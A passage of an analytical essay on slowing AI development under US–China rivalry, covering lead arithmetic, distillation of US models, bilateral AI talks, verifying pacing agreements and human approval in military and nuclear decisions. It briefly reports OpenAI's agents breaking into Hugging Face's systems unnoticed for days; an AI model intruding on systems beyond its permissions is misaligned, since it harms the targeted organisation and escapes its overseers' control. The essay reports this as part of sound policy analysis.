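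Banks, hospitals and government agencies are more likely to pay for caution, because a faulty model could expose their data or leave them liable to others. Their contracts could require a waiting period or an outside evaluation. A developer that skipped the wait would lose those sales, even if it had the best model.

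## Whether slowdowns survive rivalry between states

An American law can hold every American developer to the same pace, but it can't bind developers in China. Amodei therefore accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

### How much delay a lead can buy

If the United States slows to half speed and China does not slow down, a six-month American lead lasts twelve months, by the same arithmetic as for two companies. More generally, a lead of L months lasts L ÷ (1 − s) months if the leader moves at a fraction s of the follower's speed.

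A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total delay stays the same. If the US has a six-month lead and works at half speed, the lead lasts twelve months. The US does six months' worth of work in that time, so it ends up six months behind its original schedule. At 80% speed, the lead lasts 30 months and the US does 24 months' worth of work, which is again a six-month delay. A six-month lead therefore gives the US six extra months to correct AI systems, however gradual the slowdown.

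This assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how the gap would change if the US slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into domestic ones, such as Chinese chips, talent and data, and those that come from the US. The American sources include smuggled chips, espionage, training environments bought from US suppliers, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

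If h is the homegrown share of China's progress and the rest slows in proportion to the US, China moves at h + (1 − h)s. The gap then closes at a rate of h(1 − s), and the total delay the US can accumulate before China catches up rises from L to L ÷ h. The table shows that delay in months.

| Homegrown share of China's progress | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 6 | 12 |
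| 75% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 25% | 12 | 24 | 48 |

If the leader slows to half speed, a six-month lead over China lasts 12 months when all of China's progress is homegrown and 24 months when half of it is. Sacks's warning that adversaries would catch up is strongest in the first row and much weaker in the last.

Copying probably also becomes less useful as the follower catches up, because a model can learn little from one that is no better. In that case, China could overtake the US only by its own efforts, and the US could stay in first place even if it slowed to the speed China can reach without copying.

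Blocking the copying would help the US more than waiting for it to slow. If 75% of China's progress is homegrown and the US cut off the rest, China would move at 75% of its old speed. The US could then also slow to 75% and keep its whole lead indefinitely, unless China found a substitute for what it lost. This is roughly why tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation, which they think plausibly has a large effect and is easier to fix than the other leaks.

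The effect on Chinese companies also depends on the kind of slowdown. They can distill only models they can reach, so Anthropic's hold on general release denies them a model to learn from even if Anthropic keeps improving its models internally. A waiting period before a model may assist the company's own researchers has no direct effect on copiers until it delays a release, and neither measure prevents chip smuggling.

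### How long the lead is

Recent estimates of the lead range from about two months to more than a year. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and looked up when a closed model on public sale first matched their scores. Epoch AI, a research group, compares Chinese and American models on its own capabilities index. Two estimates cover only hacking ability, one from the UK's AI Security Institute and one from Epoch's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

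| Estimate | Chinese models | Ability tested | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at its release on November 4, 93 days by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | All since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

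Raschka's figure grew by 29 days over a 29-day period because no better open-weight Chinese model had appeared. Any estimate of this kind rises between releases and drops when a new model arrives. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting smooth lines to both countries' scores and measuring the distance between them.

The lag also depends on the skill. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported joint tests by the British and American governments. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) says Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. On Raschka's general measure, the same model was only 95 days behind when its weights came out.

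*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. Even a small difference in scores can take months to close. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index in early 2026, or four months. At that rate, a 5-point gap, which is around 3% of a score of about 160, would take two and a half months to close.

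For pacing, these figures probably understate the American lead. They measure how long ago American models reached the current Chinese level, but Amodei's limit depends on how long China would need to reach the current American level. If Chinese developers need two months to make the progress American developers make in one, a three-month lag means a six-month lead. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic had three by December, and Chinese companies may have some as well.

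### How much distillation explains

Nobody has a good estimate of h. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, collects figures published by Anthropic, which attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax, one of the four, reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

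| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot, which makes Kimi | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

SCSP notes that these are allegations from the provider, that they cover different periods, and that no one has independently verified the counts. The counts also don't match the companies' success very well. Moonshot makes the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, but Anthropic attributes about an eighth as many exchanges to it as to Alibaba. A model might learn more from a few well-chosen exchanges than from many careless ones, so we can infer little about h from the counts alone.

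Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is standard, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models.

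Chinese developers also have strong reasons to find their own improvements. Brookings, another think tank, describes how US export controls and a shortage of capital have pushed them toward more efficient methods. Analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) likewise said that distillation was not the only explanation. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that borrowing also goes the other way, with prominent American developers now building products on Chinese open models.

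Anthropic makes the boldest forecast. According to The Decoder, it believes China stays close to the US through smuggled chips, access to US computing power in foreign data centers, and distillation, and that closing these loopholes would give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially if Washington closed them. But if it is right, closing them would allow a much longer slowdown, because a 12-month lead would leave room for a year of delay even if all of China's remaining progress came from its own work.

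SCSP concedes that benchmark scores can't distinguish copying from Chinese engineering. A long hold on new American models would provide better evidence. If Chinese progress slowed noticeably a few months into the hold, h would be well below 100%. Anthropic's hold is too narrow to test this reliably, since Chinese companies can still learn from OpenAI's and Google's latest models.

### What the two governments have said

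In September 2026, the US and China held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, although their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The new dialogue followed a meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the US had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the dialogue with President Trump's public position. Two days before China confirmed the dialogue, Trump told the UN that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with President Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

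Later that week, the two leaders agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China was less definite in its account of the talks. It said that the two sides can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*.

They met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

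Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that both leaders wanted people involved in all military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

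Nothing the two governments have announced would limit how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could still help people correct AI systems, because one country could learn from the other's accidents. But a government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI took days to notice that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### What China wants

Chinese officials have talked about control and access much more than speed. Alongside Trump in September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control. In his essay proposing an AI slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry responded by calling the essay a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

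Chip controls create a difficulty for Amodei's plan. They lengthen the lead that makes an American slowdown possible, but they also convince China that the slowdown is a way to keep it in second place. Xi made looser controls one of his main requests in September, and the US tightened them just before the November summit. The US could offer to relax some controls in return for a limit that it can verify, but it would give up part of its lead before knowing whether the limit would last.

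China is also building support elsewhere. In July, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

Some Chinese researchers are uneasy about the race but see no way to leave it. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level software at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match that work within six months to a year. Liu argues that slacking off or sabotaging model training would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would end Liu's career anyway. Liu reasons like a player in the prisoner's dilemma, and Karnofsky gives almost the same reason for not dropping out.

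Liu also doesn't trust Anthropic and OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and wants it to be open and cheap for everyone. An incident at Hugging Face somewhat supports this view. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that when his team tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's intruding agents, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team defended itself with an open Chinese model instead.

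One engineer's post can't show what Chinese researchers think in general. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the "we'd-better-stop moment" that American executives were having. But the post suggests that promising shared access might win more Chinese support for pacing than another warning about the danger would.

### What an agreement would have to verify

At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. A shared limit on the pace of deployment would be much harder to verify than most arms treaties, because copying a model takes minutes and satellites can't detect it.

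| Promise | What inspectors would check | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Build no more large data centers | Construction and electricity use | Mostly, with satellites |
| Release no model above an agreed level | Test scores of public models | Yes |
| Limit the computing power of a training run | What the chips are working on | Hardly |
| Wait before using a new model for research | Internal logs | No |
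| Have a person approve every strike | Targeting records and review times | No |

The promises that outsiders can check would do the least to slow recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can check a limit on releases, but it leaves companies free to use better models internally. Satellite images can show where a data center is, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even a good estimate of a country's computing power would be little evidence about its best model, since outsiders have often overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used.

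Inspectors would therefore need to work inside the companies, as Amodei's embedded evaluators would. The US and Russia accepted intrusive inspection under the New START treaty, which allowed each of them 18 on-site inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. But a close look at a training run, unlike a count of the warheads on a missile, might teach inspectors how to build a better system. A neutral team that both governments trusted could do the inspections and tell them only whether each side had kept to the limit, as with an agreement between companies.

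A country with a lead can tolerate some delay in detecting cheating. Suppose both countries agree to move at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed. It gains half a month on the other every month, so China would need six months of undetected cheating to erase a three-month American lead. China, already behind, would fall back another half month for every month of undetected American cheating, so it has reason to demand stricter inspection than the US does.

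### Human approval in war

Human sign-off is hardest to keep in war, where a delay can let a target escape or an enemy shoot first. The Pentagon's long-standing Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress.

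A company that supplies the AI can try to set stricter terms. In February 2026, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defense, but argued that current models were too unreliable for them. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic challenged in court. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept people responsible for the use of force.

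The dispute shows how little a single supplier can do to keep a person involved in the decision, because the Pentagon could punish Anthropic and turn to a competitor the same day. A limit that Congress wrote into law would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

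Reviewers could have reached this rate without rushing, because many people can review targets at once. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of one person's attention would take 125 people working one eight-hour shift, and the US military can easily find that many. The time reviewers actually spent on each target matters more, as does whether they had any information that didn't come from the system, but the Pentagon has published neither.

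Speed also matters much more against some targets than others. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes on average and may leave at any moment. It would leave during a ten-minute review about 39% of the time (1 − e^(−10/20)). A building will still be there after an hour, though the people inside may have left. Commanders may also want to hit many buildings before the enemy can react. A rule could therefore set a minimum review time for fixed targets and allow faster approval for moving ones.

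### The school in Minab

One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek reports that press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault.

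Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. If a supplier can't learn how the military used its model, it can't use a fatal mistake to correct the model.

The possible causes call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer reading the same file might also have approved the strike, and only a fresh image or a second source would have helped. If others ignored someone's warning, the review worked but the reviewer lacked the power to stop the attack. If officers trusted the system too much, they needed more time and regular tests with planted errors, as in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. All three may have contributed.

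It is not clear that the Trump–Xi agreement, as Bessent described it, would have prevented any of them. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fuller wording, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". No one has defined "major", and a single strike among a thousand might not count. If a person did make the final decision at Minab, as Amodei's description implies, the strike would have met the standard anyway.

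### Nuclear weapons

The US and China have been clearer about nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The US had already adopted a broader policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the information a president receives as well as the order to launch.

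Restraint is easier here because launching faster gains very little. Both countries have missiles on submarines that could survive a first strike, so a president who waits for better information can still retaliate. A mistaken launch could destroy both countries. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A system that launched automatically on the same data might have started a nuclear war.

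In the two-player game described earlier, each country does better by keeping a person in the launch decision, whatever the other does. Neither has to inspect the other's command centers before promising to do this, and neither gains much by breaking the promise. Keeping a person in conventional targeting decisions is harder to sustain, because an army that identifies and hits targets faster can win battles, and its mistakes mostly harm other people.

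The incentive could weaken. The Pentagon has reported that China is developing the ability to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, which would leave its leaders only minutes to decide. If AI also interprets the radar and satellite data, the person who decides may have no independent basis for doubting its interpretation. Petrov doubted his system's warning of five missiles partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more.
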